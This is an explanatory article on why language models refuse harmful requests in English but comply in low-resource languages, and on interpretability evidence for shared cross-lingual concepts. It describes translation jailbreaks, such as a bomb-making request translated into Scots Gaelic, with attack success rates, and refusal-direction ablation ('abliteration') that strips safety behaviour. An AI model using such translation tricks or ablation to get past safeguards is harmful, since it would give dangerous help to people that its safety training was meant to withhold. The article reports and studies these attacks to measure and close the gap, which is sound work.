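# Shared cross-lingual concept representations and language-invariant refusal

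## What it means to refuse the same request in every language

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Most of that training is in English, although the models can use many other languages. A model's refusal is language-invariant if the model makes the same choice, to refuse or to answer, in every language in which it understands the request. Many models refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in Swahili or Yoruba. Interpretability research, which studies the numbers a model computes between input and output, suggests that the middle layers of multilingual models represent meaning in a form largely shared across many languages. If so, refusal based on that shared form might treat translations alike where training on example texts does not.

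In a well-known case, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate a request for instructions on building an explosive device from household materials into Scots Gaelic, and sent it to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 replied in Gaelic that this was possible and began a numbered list of steps. Tech.co reported that the chatbot refused the English wording, and in the study GPT-4 rejected 99% of 520 harmful requests in English. Scots Gaelic is a low-resource language, meaning that little text in it is available for training models. The news site BGR's *ChatGPT 'Hack' That Used Uncommon Languages To Get Banned Info* noted that The Register had also obtained a rather garbled answer to the Gaelic prompt, and that the trick later seemed to stop working. The general problem has persisted. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction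 Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that an older open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, complied with 5% of harmful requests in English and 92% in Tajik.

Two requests are equivalent to humans if a competent bilingual reader would take them to ask for the same thing, as a reader of English and Gaelic would with these two prompts. The model's failure to treat them alike resembles an adversarial example under some definitions. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes adversarial examples as slight alterations that people cannot perceive and that completely change a classifier's output. A translation doesn't fit this description, because anyone can see that the words have changed. Goodfellow, who coined the term, uses a wider definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), where an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs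 to make a model err. This definition depends on correct behaviour rather than human perception, so the change need not be small. A translated request fits it well, because people notice the change of language but disregard it as irrelevant to whether the request deserves an answer. However, there isn't always an attacker, since the model also errs when a Yoruba speaker simply types in Yoruba.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2018) divides the errors of neural networks into too much sensitivity to irrelevant changes and too much invariance to relevant ones. A model that refuses a request in English but complies in Gaelic is too sensitive. A developer who pushes hard against that failure could well end up with the opposite error, a model so invariant that it mistakes a question about how to treat poisoning for one about how to poison someone.

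### The invariance gap

Let x be a request and T(x) its translation. Language-invariant refusal requires

P(refuse | x) = P(refuse | T(x)),

and the invariance gap is the difference, P(refuse | x) − P(refuse | T(x)). If x is English and harmful, a positive gap means that the model protects less well in the other language. In practice researchers estimate the gap from many requests at once. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali and subtracted the Somali refusal rate from the English one. For one of them, Aya-23-8B, this came to 0.83 − 0.05 = 0.78. An average of this sort can conceal disagreements that cancel out: Aya refused 82 requests in English only and 4 in Somali only. Had those two counts been equal, the average gap would have been zero while the model still treated many individual requests differently, so the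 equation has to hold request by request.

It means little, however, unless T(x) is still the same request as x. Machine translation does not guarantee this. Yong and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 took a request for a hacking script to mean a theatre script, and their study did not establish how often the translation caused such replies and how often the model did. Later studies rely more on people. Ivanova reviewed every machine translation by hand, drawing on fluent Russian and a background in Turkish and Farsi to judge the Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers corrected translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then wrote a localised version of each harmful request in the idiom of the community. The localised version departs from the English wording but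 keeps its intent, so human equivalence covers it too.

Researchers also have to decide which requests count as the same before they look at the model. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) build this into their formal treatment in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, where an external audit determines which requests share the same safety-relevant intent, using no evidence from the model. Without this rule, anyone could explain away a failure by declaring afterwards that the two requests were different.

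Human equivalence does not settle whether a request deserves refusal. Another of Yong and colleagues' test requests asks for a tool to get around government censorship and surveillance. GPT-4 answered in Zulu by describing a virtual private network. The study scored this as a successful attack, though many readers would call it good advice. As Ivanova notes, what deserves refusal varies with culture and law. Language-invariant refusal requires only that changing the language alone does not change the outcome.

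To refuse the same request in another language, the model must also understand that language. Aya's gap of 0.78 between English and Somali mostly reflects how badly it knows Somali, which is not among the 23 languages its developer lists. In Somali it gave 5 refusals, 4 harmful answers and 91 replies that were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. It gave 17 harmful answers in English. When Dahir tried 50 harmless Somali requests, Aya gave a helpful reply to 2% of them. Scoring rules can also hide this problem. Yong and colleagues counted replies saying that the model did not understand the language as rejections, which makes incomprehension look like safety. Understanding comes in degrees, so any study has to choose a test of it and a cut-off.

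Even with both conditions met, equal refusal is too weak a requirement. A model that refuses everything in every language has an invariance gap of zero. So does a model that sorts requests properly in English but refuses everything in Yoruba, if the researcher tests only harmful requests. Testing harmless requests too would reveal the second model's problem, because it answers them in English and refuses them in Yoruba. The first model's problem is visible only in the refusal rates themselves. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses a measure called selectivity, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and one that makes no mistakes scores 100 points.

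*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduces MORBench, which contains 8,400 harmless requests that look toxic but should be answered, written in seven languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) adds a check on language consistency, which is whether the model replies in the language of the prompt. The definition of language-invariant refusal does not include this, but a refusal in English is of limited use to someone who reads only Swahili.

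### Activations, directions and interventions

The equation above describes behaviour. To ask why a gap arises, researchers look at what happens between prompt and reply.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in current models, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to each token's vector, computed from that token and the ones before it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, so a refusal begins as a high probability for an opening such as "Sorry". Aziz et al. and Oppong et al. both study the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model can draw on the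 whole request.

Two dimensions are enough to show the ideas. Imagine a model whose activations at some middle layer hold only two numbers, and suppose that requests in English and in two invented languages, B and C, produce these averages:

| Requests | Average activation | Projection on the harm direction | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (4, 1) | 4 | refuses |
| English, harmless | (0, 1) | 0 | answers |
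| B, harmful | (1, 5) | 1 | answers |
| B, harmless | (0, 4) | 0 | answers |
| C, harmful | (4, 7) | 4 | refuses |
| C, harmless | (0, 7) | 0 | answers |

A direction is an arrow in this space. Subtracting the harmless English average from the harmful one gives (4, 0). Scaled to length 1, this becomes (1, 0), called the harm direction because moving along it leads from harmless requests to harmful ones. The projection of an activation onto a direction is the distance the activation extends along it. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, so for harmful requests in B it is 1 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 1. In this example, the model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 2.

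The harmful activations in English and C lie 6 units apart, yet the model refuses both because the difference between them is perpendicular to the harm direction. Ahnouch and Elaachak prove the general result for a linear model without noise. They write the refusal margin as M(x) = u·h(x) − τ, where h(x) is the activation, u the direction that the model or a classifier reads, and τ the threshold. The margin stays the same across a set of equivalent requests exactly when u is perpendicular to every difference between their activations. Language-invariant refusal requires only that the margins stay on the same side of zero, so both activations and margins can differ between languages. In language B, the margin falls from 4 − 2 = 2 in English to 1 − 2 = −1 in translation, an example of what they call a directed unsafe failure.

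Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In language B the harmful-minus-harmless difference is (1, 1), and its cosine similarity with the English difference, (4, 0), is about 0.71. Oppong and colleagues also compute a retained component, which takes length into account. It is the dot product of the two differences divided by the dot product of the English difference with itself, expressed as a percentage. Here it is 4/16, or 25%, which means that the difference in B points roughly the same way as the English one but is only a quarter as long when measured along the English direction.

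A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Oppong and colleagues use one that computes the probability of harm from an activation h as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They learn w and b from English prompts, then apply the probe unchanged to other languages. In the table, a probe with its threshold at a projection of 0.5 would classify all six rows correctly, although the model answers harmful requests in B. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it.

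Researchers test a direction's effect by intervening on the model's activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction r to the activation, giving h + αr, and ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along r, leaving h − r(r·h). Ablating the harm direction turns the harmful English average (4, 1) into (0, 1), which is the harmless average, so the model answers. Steering harmful requests in B by 3 units along the harm direction gives (4, 5), and the model refuses. The same steering moves harmless requests in B to (3, 4), so the model over-refuses by rejecting those as well. In experiments on real models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, look for a refusal direction, whose removal suppresses refusal and whose addition induces it. They add the direction at a single layer but remove it at every layer and token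 position. The harm direction has both effects in the toy model, but real models may have separate directions for harm and refusal.

### From training on text to a chain of three links

Input-level training is safety training on example texts and desired responses. It changes the model's internal states by altering the weights, but its objective has no term that refers to those states. Examples include supervised fine-tuning on sample refusals and ordinary preference training, which makes a preferred response more probable than a rejected one. Suppose one model has learned to refuse a certain meaning and another has learned to refuse the English phrases that usually express it. Both fit a set of English examples equally well, so the training objective does not favor the model that would also refuse in Gaelic. Yong and colleagues class their result as mismatched generalization, in which a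 model's abilities generalize to languages where its safety training does not.

A representation-based defence detects harm, or triggers refusal, from the model's internal activations. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged. It finds the layer where translations are most similar to each other compared with unrelated sentences, measured by cosine similarity, and trains a small harm classifier on the activations there. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to detect harm from the layer where activations group most strongly by meaning rather than by language, which the paper calls the semantic bottleneck. It then trains the model itself to respond in accordance with what the network detects. A defence counts as representation-based if any part of it uses activations, so *LASA* qualifies even though it also trains on example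 texts. An outsider cannot build such a defence for a closed model, because only the developer can see its activations.

Yang and colleagues trace the multilingual gap to a mismatch between understanding that languages share and safety training that remains tied to the languages of its examples. The hope of repairing it from the inside rests on a chain of three links:

1. Languages share meaning. In the shared middle layers, where activations group more by meaning than by language, equivalent requests have similar representations.
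2. The model, or a classifier attached to it, reads harm from that shared meaning, so that what it learned from English examples also picks out harmful requests in Gaelic.
3. The reading produces refusal in every language, and a low reading lets a harmless request through.

Comparing the activations of translations tests whether languages share meaning. Applying an English-trained probe to other languages tests whether harm can be read from their activations, and steering and ablation test whether what the probe detects affects the reply. Aziz and colleagues point out that a model that fails to recognise a harmful request gives the user the same answer as one that recognises it but fails to act, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two. These failures need different repairs. Lowering the threshold would be enough in language B, because harmful requests there still score above harmless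 ones. If harmful and harmless requests in B had the same projection, no threshold on that direction could separate them, and the developer would have to find another direction that does or change how the model represents the language.

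## What safety training on text carries over to other languages

The evidence that safety training fails to reach some languages begins with two studies of GPT-4. In one, Yong and colleagues sent it 520 harmful requests in twelve languages besides English and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 engaged with 53% of the requests in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, compared with 1% in English. The Hmong and Guarani figures are lower mainly because GPT-4 handled those languages badly, and about two-thirds of its replies in them neither helped nor refused. The study's headline figure of 79% is the success rate for an attacker who tries each request in all four languages and needs only one to work. In the other eight languages, the engagement rate ranged from 0.6% in Italian, slightly below English, to 13% in Bengali.

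In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built the MultiJail dataset by having native speakers translate 315 English requests into nine languages, to avoid machine translation errors. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 1% of the requests in English, 3.6% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, 4.1% in Arabic, Korean and Thai, and 10.2% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have the least text on the web. ChatGPT, then running on the older GPT-3.5, went from 0.6% in English to 14.9% in the last group. With machine translations instead of human ones, ChatGPT's average outside English rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%, so bad translation explains little of the gap in these languages. The two teams both put GPT-4's Bengali rate at about 13%, even though they used different requests and judges.

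Further safety training in several languages can narrow the gap. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 English examples, 15 of them harmful requests with safe answers, and translate them into the nine languages. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the resulting 500 examples cut its average unsafe rate outside English from 10.2% to 4.0%. They trained and tested in the same languages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language left out of training would also benefit. Raising the share of harmful requests in the training data made the model even safer but less accurate on general tests.

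### The gap in newer models

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six newer models in ten languages. For six of those languages, the table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to 200 plainly worded harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Model | English | Arabic | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
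| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 15.5 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 13.5 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 19.0 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |

The unsafe rates of the two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, vary little across languages. A difference of two points is four requests, and Claude's worst languages include English. Atil and colleagues also used the 520 requests from the 2023 GPT-4 study. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 0.8% of them in Bengali, where GPT-4 had engaged with 13%. The four open-weight models are much less safe in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu than in English, except for Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili. Its 17% unsafe rate there is low for that model, but it may reflect incomprehension,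 since the rate leaves out invalid replies. On the 520 requests, its Swahili rate was 36%.

The measured gap depends heavily on which languages a study includes. Three studies tested Qwen2.5-14B. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested it in twelve European languages and found an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.6% in the six with more text and 3.8% in the six with less. Atil and colleagues found an ASR of 40% in Swahili, and Ivanova found 92% in Tajik. The studies used different requests, but a developer who tested only European languages could easily conclude that this model had no problem.

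A developer's headline refusal rate may cover only English. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that violate its policies, but the tests were only in English. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84%, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It also reports an over-refusal rate of 0.06%. None of the seven languages is a low-resource language like Swahili or Yoruba. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic measured the gap between English and several low-resource languages, but in accuracy rather than refusal.

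So the gap on plain requests has become small in widely used languages for at least some leading models, and Atil and colleagues' results extend this to Swahili and Telugu. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained on harmful requests in many languages, or English training alone may have carried over once the models knew the other languages well enough. The rates are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart takes experiments with known training data.

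### English training that lowered toxicity in 17 languages

The best-explained case of transfer comes from Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. Two of the three, Yong and Bach, had also worked on the 2023 study of GPT-4. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

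where π is the model in training, π₀ the model before training, y⁺ and y⁻ the preferred and rejected responses to x, and β a constant. Only the probabilities of texts appear in this expression, which makes it input-level training in the strict sense.

They trained on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, then had the models continue toxic prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, perhaps because they trained only a small set of added weights in that model.

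Li and colleagues then looked for the cause inside mGPT. Part of each transformer layer, called the MLP, adds this vector to the residual stream:

Σⱼ f(kⱼ·x) vⱼ

Each neuron j compares the incoming vector x with its key vector kⱼ. The better they match, the more of its value vector vⱼ the neuron adds, and vⱼ makes certain next words more likely. Of the 100 value vectors most similar to a toxicity probe trained on English comments, 36 belonged to neurons that were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Several of these 36 vectors promote words for one concept in many languages, and the neurons also responded to toxic prompts in other languages. After the English training, their activity fell in all 17 languages. Directly reducing the activity of these 36 neurons, without any training, cut average toxicity across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training evidently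 changed components that mGPT uses in every language tested.

Toxicity tended to fall more in languages whose representations matched those of English more closely. Li and colleagues measured this match by sentence retrieval, which compares the model's internal representations to find a sentence's English translation. Retrieval accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity at r = 0.73, and toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues tested no low-resource languages because their toxicity scorer doesn't cover them.

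This is a strong result, but refusal is a harder test. Training can make continuations less toxic just by turning down neurons that promote toxic words, whereas a model that refuses has to recognise a harmful request, which may contain no offensive word, and start a different kind of reply. Li and colleagues contrast their finding with the weak transfer that earlier studies found for refusal.

### Rebuilding refusal from English alone

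*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* applies DPO to refusal itself. The team started with versions of Llama-3.1 8B and 70B that other developers had "abliterated" by permanently removing the refusal direction from the weights. It then retrained them on RefusEU, a new dataset of harmful requests in twelve European languages, with a refusal to each request as the preferred answer and a compliant reply as the rejected one. Each language has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests. The six lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table gives the ASR in percent.

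| Training data | Pairs | 8B, English | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, English | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (abliterated) | 0 | 74.7 | 59.0 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.05 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

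Training on English pairs alone removed most of the harmful replies in every language, but the 70B model still had an ASR of 20% in Slovenian and 14% in Slovak, compared with almost zero in English. Training on all twelve languages lowered those two rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. The paper concludes that English-only training is insufficient and that the balanced data gave the lowest ASR at both model sizes, a claim that NASK, the Polish research institute behind the project, repeats on its website. But in the paper's own figures, the 8B model's average ASR over all languages was lower after English-only training (2.5%) than after balanced training (3.5%).

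After English-only training, the 8B model often failed to work properly, which weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence yet that English is enough. It answered only 23% of the Slovak requests in Slovak and 41% of the Czech ones in Czech. On short harmless tasks in the lower-resource languages, such as rephrasing a sentence, its average correctness score fell from 2.05 to 1.14 on a scale that starts at 1. All the training requests were harmful and all the preferred answers were refusals, so the model may have learned to refuse more requests of every kind, which its ASR would not reveal. The 70B model kept answering in the language of the request and scored about 3.5 on the same tasks, so its Slovenian gap is more informative than the 8B model's apparent success.

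Runs that each trained on a single language, all with the 8B model and 2,889 pairs, allow a fairer comparison. In Latvian, the English-trained model had an ASR of 6% and the Latvian-trained model had 8%. Both answered in Latvian about half the time, so switching languages doesn't account for the difference. The Latvian-trained model transferred poorly to English, where its ASR was 35%. This may be partly because the Latvian pairs gave the model a weaker contrast to learn from. A reviewer who checked 100 rejected answers per language found 93 of the English ones dangerous but only 63 of the Latvian ones. Even so, English training protected Latvian about as well as Latvian training did, which would be very hard to explain if the model had learned only to react to English phrases.

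### Why the same training can transfer or fail

A small calculation shows how training on text can produce either result. Suppose that a harmful English request activates two features in the model. One responds to its meaning, with strength a, and other languages activate it too. The other responds to its English wording, with strength b, and they don't. Harmless requests activate neither. If the model's refusal score starts with no weight on either feature, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, increases each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature. The weights end up in the ratio a to b, so a harmful English request scores in proportion to a² + b². A translation that activates the meaning feature at a fraction q of its English strength scores in proportion to qa². Relative to English, the translation's score is

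qa² / (a² + b²),

which is also the retained component in this example. Suppose the model refuses when the score exceeds half the English value. With a = 2 and b = 1 the ratio is 0.8q, and the model refuses the translation as long as q is above 0.625. With a = b the ratio is 0.5q, and the model never refuses the translation, even at q = 1, where it registers the meaning as strongly as in English.

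Now train on equal numbers of examples in n languages, each with its own wording feature of strength b. Every harmful example activates the meaning feature, but only one in n activates any given wording feature, so the weights end up in the ratio na to b. A language left out of training then scores

qna² / (na² + b²)

relative to the languages in it. With a = b, this rises from 0.5q for one training language to about 0.92q for eleven. In the calculation, variety helps because it makes any one language's wording a poor guide to harm. The 70B model behaved roughly this way. Training on the eleven other languages cut its ASR in English from 81% to 2.4%, without a single English example.

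Real models have far more features and don't start from zero. Meta had already safety-trained Llama, and abliteration removes one direction, so much of the earlier refusal mechanism may remain. Training on a few thousand English pairs might then reconnect the model to a multilingual refusal mechanism instead of building a new one. Refusal might transfer less well in a base model with no earlier safety training.

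The RefusEU comparison also changes both the number of languages and the number of training pairs, since the twelve-language set has twelve times as many pairs as the English one. Training the 70B model on 34,668 English pairs, and separately on 2,889 pairs spread over twelve languages, would show whether more pairs or more languages closed the Slovenian gap. If a model learns to refuse based on meaning only when wording stops being a reliable cue, the small mixed set should protect untrained languages better than the large English one.

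The pattern of which languages benefit is weaker evidence for shared concepts than it looks, because shared spelling would predict the same pattern. The languages that matched English best in Li and colleagues' retrieval test, such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish, also share its alphabet and many related words. The RefusEU team likewise found similar attack success rates in Polish and Czech, and in Portuguese and Spanish, whatever the training language. Testing a language written in two alphabets, such as Serbian, would help separate the two explanations. If the model understands both versions equally well but refuses only in the alphabet closer to its training data, its refusals depend partly on the script.

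The most direct test would be to repeat Li and colleagues' neuron experiment for refusal. A researcher would train a model to refuse in English only, find the neurons whose response to harmful English requests changed most, and set them back to their earlier values while the model reads requests in each language. If refusal then disappears in every language, the training had attached it to shared components. If it disappears only in English, refusal in the other languages depended on something else. Where the trained model still complies with a translated request, a low q may be the reason. Researchers can estimate q without safety training by comparing a model's activations on translations of the same sentence.

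## Evidence that models map languages onto common concepts

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared models' last-token activations at every layer on 5,260 pairs of matching English and Chinese sentences. They subtracted the average similarity of non-matching sentences from the cosine similarity at each layer. Translations were more similar than non-matching sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for the mainly English Llama-2 and Llama-3, the mainly Chinese Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, a multilingual model with no dominant language.

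The subtraction matters because some of what a model computes is the same for any text. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how much concept activity languages share in several models. Near the top layer of Qwen3-32B, the measured sharing was largely the same as in a shuffled baseline, because some concepts there are always active.

Similarity above the baseline doesn't show that two languages represent concepts along the same directions. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether sentences that lie close together in one model also lie close together in another. Translations scored above a shuffled baseline, even in comparisons between the English model and models of Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek or Amharic. These models share no weights, so even if they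 arrange meanings in the same pattern, there is no reason for a harm direction from the English model to mean anything in the Swahili one. Refusal learned in English needs shared directions to carry over to another language. Cosine similarity within one model is a better test of whether languages share directions, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

### Reading middle layers as words

The logit lens shows which word a model would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer. It converts that layer's activations into next-token probabilities, as the model itself does after its last layer. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used it on Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left the Chinese blank. The team chose words that are a single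 token in both Chinese and English so they could read the probability of each version directly.

In the first half of the layers, neither word had any noticeable probability. Then the probability of "flower" rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to 70 and Chinese from layer 71. The same happened when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, a task that involves no translation.

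Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers hold concepts, and that English words score highest there under the logit lens because training on mostly English text placed them closest to those concepts. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English first, because the lens detects only the part of an activation that affects the next word, and by their measure that part is small until about layer 70.

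A simplified version of their explanation uses three numbers per activation: one for the concept of a flower, one for language and one for everything else. Suppose the middle-layer activation is (2, 0, 5), the output vector for the English word is (0.8, −0.6, 0) and the one for the Chinese word is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Each word's score is its dot product with the activation, so English scores 1.6 and Chinese 1.2. The lens therefore shows "flower", although the activation's language coordinate is zero. If later layers raise that coordinate to 1, the scores become 1.0 and 2.0, and the model writes the Chinese word. The lens can therefore show an English word even if the underlying concept has nothing English in it. It can show that the meaning is readable before the model has settled on a word in the output language, but not what form the rest of the activation takes or whether later layers depend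 on it.

### Moving a concept from one translation to another

Activation patching tests causation more directly, because researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and observe how the output changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied this method to word translation in Llama 2 7B. In their first experiment, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in the source prompt, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the target prompt. They copied the activation at the last token of the source prompt into the same position in the target prompt, one layer at a time.

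| Layer of the copied activation | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| After 16 | "book" in Italian |

At this position, the model determines the output language before the concept. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite parallel work on factual recall that found the reverse. Patching studies also need to check what information a copied activation carries. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) runs each patch in Gemma twice, once with the activation from the matching example and once with an activation from a different example. If both change the output language equally, the activation must carry information about language that does not depend on the example's content.

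Two explanations fit the table. The model may represent the concept of a book separately from any language, then express it in whichever language the prompt calls for. Or it may represent something specifically German, the meaning of "Buch", and have a separate route for translating German into Italian. Dumas and colleagues designed a second experiment to tell these apart:

1. They wrote source prompts that all asked for a translation of the same concept, such as "book", but between different languages. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean.
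2. They ran the model on each prompt up to the last token of the word to be translated, such as "Buch", and recorded the activation there at a chosen layer and every layer after it.
3. They averaged these activations across the prompts, separately for each layer.
4. They ran the target prompt, which asked for "lemon" from French to Chinese, and overwrote the activations at the last token of the French word with the averages, layer by layer.
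5. They let the model finish and measured the probability of each concept in each language.

The model wrote "book" in Chinese with high probability as long as the overwriting began at layer 15 or earlier. When it began later, information about the French word had already reached the end of the prompt, so the overwriting had no effect. The probability was also higher with the average activation than with one from a single prompt.

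The average is what separates the two explanations. Suppose that the activation from prompt i is c + lᵢ + eᵢ, where c is the shared concept, lᵢ depends on the language, and eᵢ is an error specific to that prompt. The average of k such activations is

c + (l₁ + … + lₖ)/k + (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k.

If prompts in different languages share a concept vector c, averaging their representations keeps c at full strength, blends the language-specific parts, and shrinks independent errors by a factor of about √k, to less than half their size with five prompts. If there were no common c, the average would contain a fifth of each of five unrelated vectors, and the model should use it poorly when translating French into Chinese. Instead, the model did better. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement seems to come from the variety of languages. Dumas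 and colleagues saw the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Llama 2 7B could also write a dictionary definition from an averaged concept representation about as well as when asked to define the word, so the average carries more than a cue for one particular word.

This result could have another explanation, because Chinese was one of the input languages, so the average already contained an activation from the Chinese word that the model was supposed to produce. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) removed this possibility by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. It tested 26 snapshots from the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages, with 256 pairs of concepts. For most language pairs, the patched model produced the inserted concept at least as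 accurately as it translated the same word normally, and it did so from early in training.

They also read the outputs by hand, which makes the improvement look less impressive. Without patching, EuroLLM sometimes copies the French word "coin", which means corner, as if it were English. It also translates "femme" as "woman" where the test expects "wife". Some of the apparent gains from patching were changes in word choices like these. Averaging over languages where the word has only one sense can determine which sense the model uses without making it any better at French. The rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that averaging removes noise. However, the patch works even with the target languages excluded, which is still good evidence that the model can express in one language a concept it took from others.

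### Shared features

Patching moves a whole activation at once. To find which parts of an activation several languages share, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a plural noun. The team trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, along with probes for grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense in 23 languages. For each property and language, they found the 32 features that most influenced the probe.

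Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature that at least two languages shared lowered the average performance of the Llama-3 probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these shared features lowered it to 64%, so a small set of features accounts for most of the drop. However, the autoencoders were trained on mostly English text and may have missed features that occur only in other languages, which would exaggerate the sharing.

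Brinkmann and colleagues also held a single feature at a high value while Llama-3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense or number of the translation and rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. But it failed for some concepts, and it usually required values higher than any the model produces by itself. Some features with a strong influence on a probe had little effect on the text. They suspect that representing a concept and using it to generate text are partly separate. Recognising harm and refusing could be partly separate in the same way.

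Researchers at Anthropic have traced how features activate one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, when it gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. They identified features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word's meaning and the language, and could change each separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever of the three languages it was reading. As with the grammatical features, this swap required activations several times their natural strength.

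The same team compared the features active on whole paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and well above the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was largest for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese, so shared spelling can't explain it. English still had an advantage, because shared features tended to push more directly towards English words than towards their equivalents in other languages.

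### Neutral or English-centred

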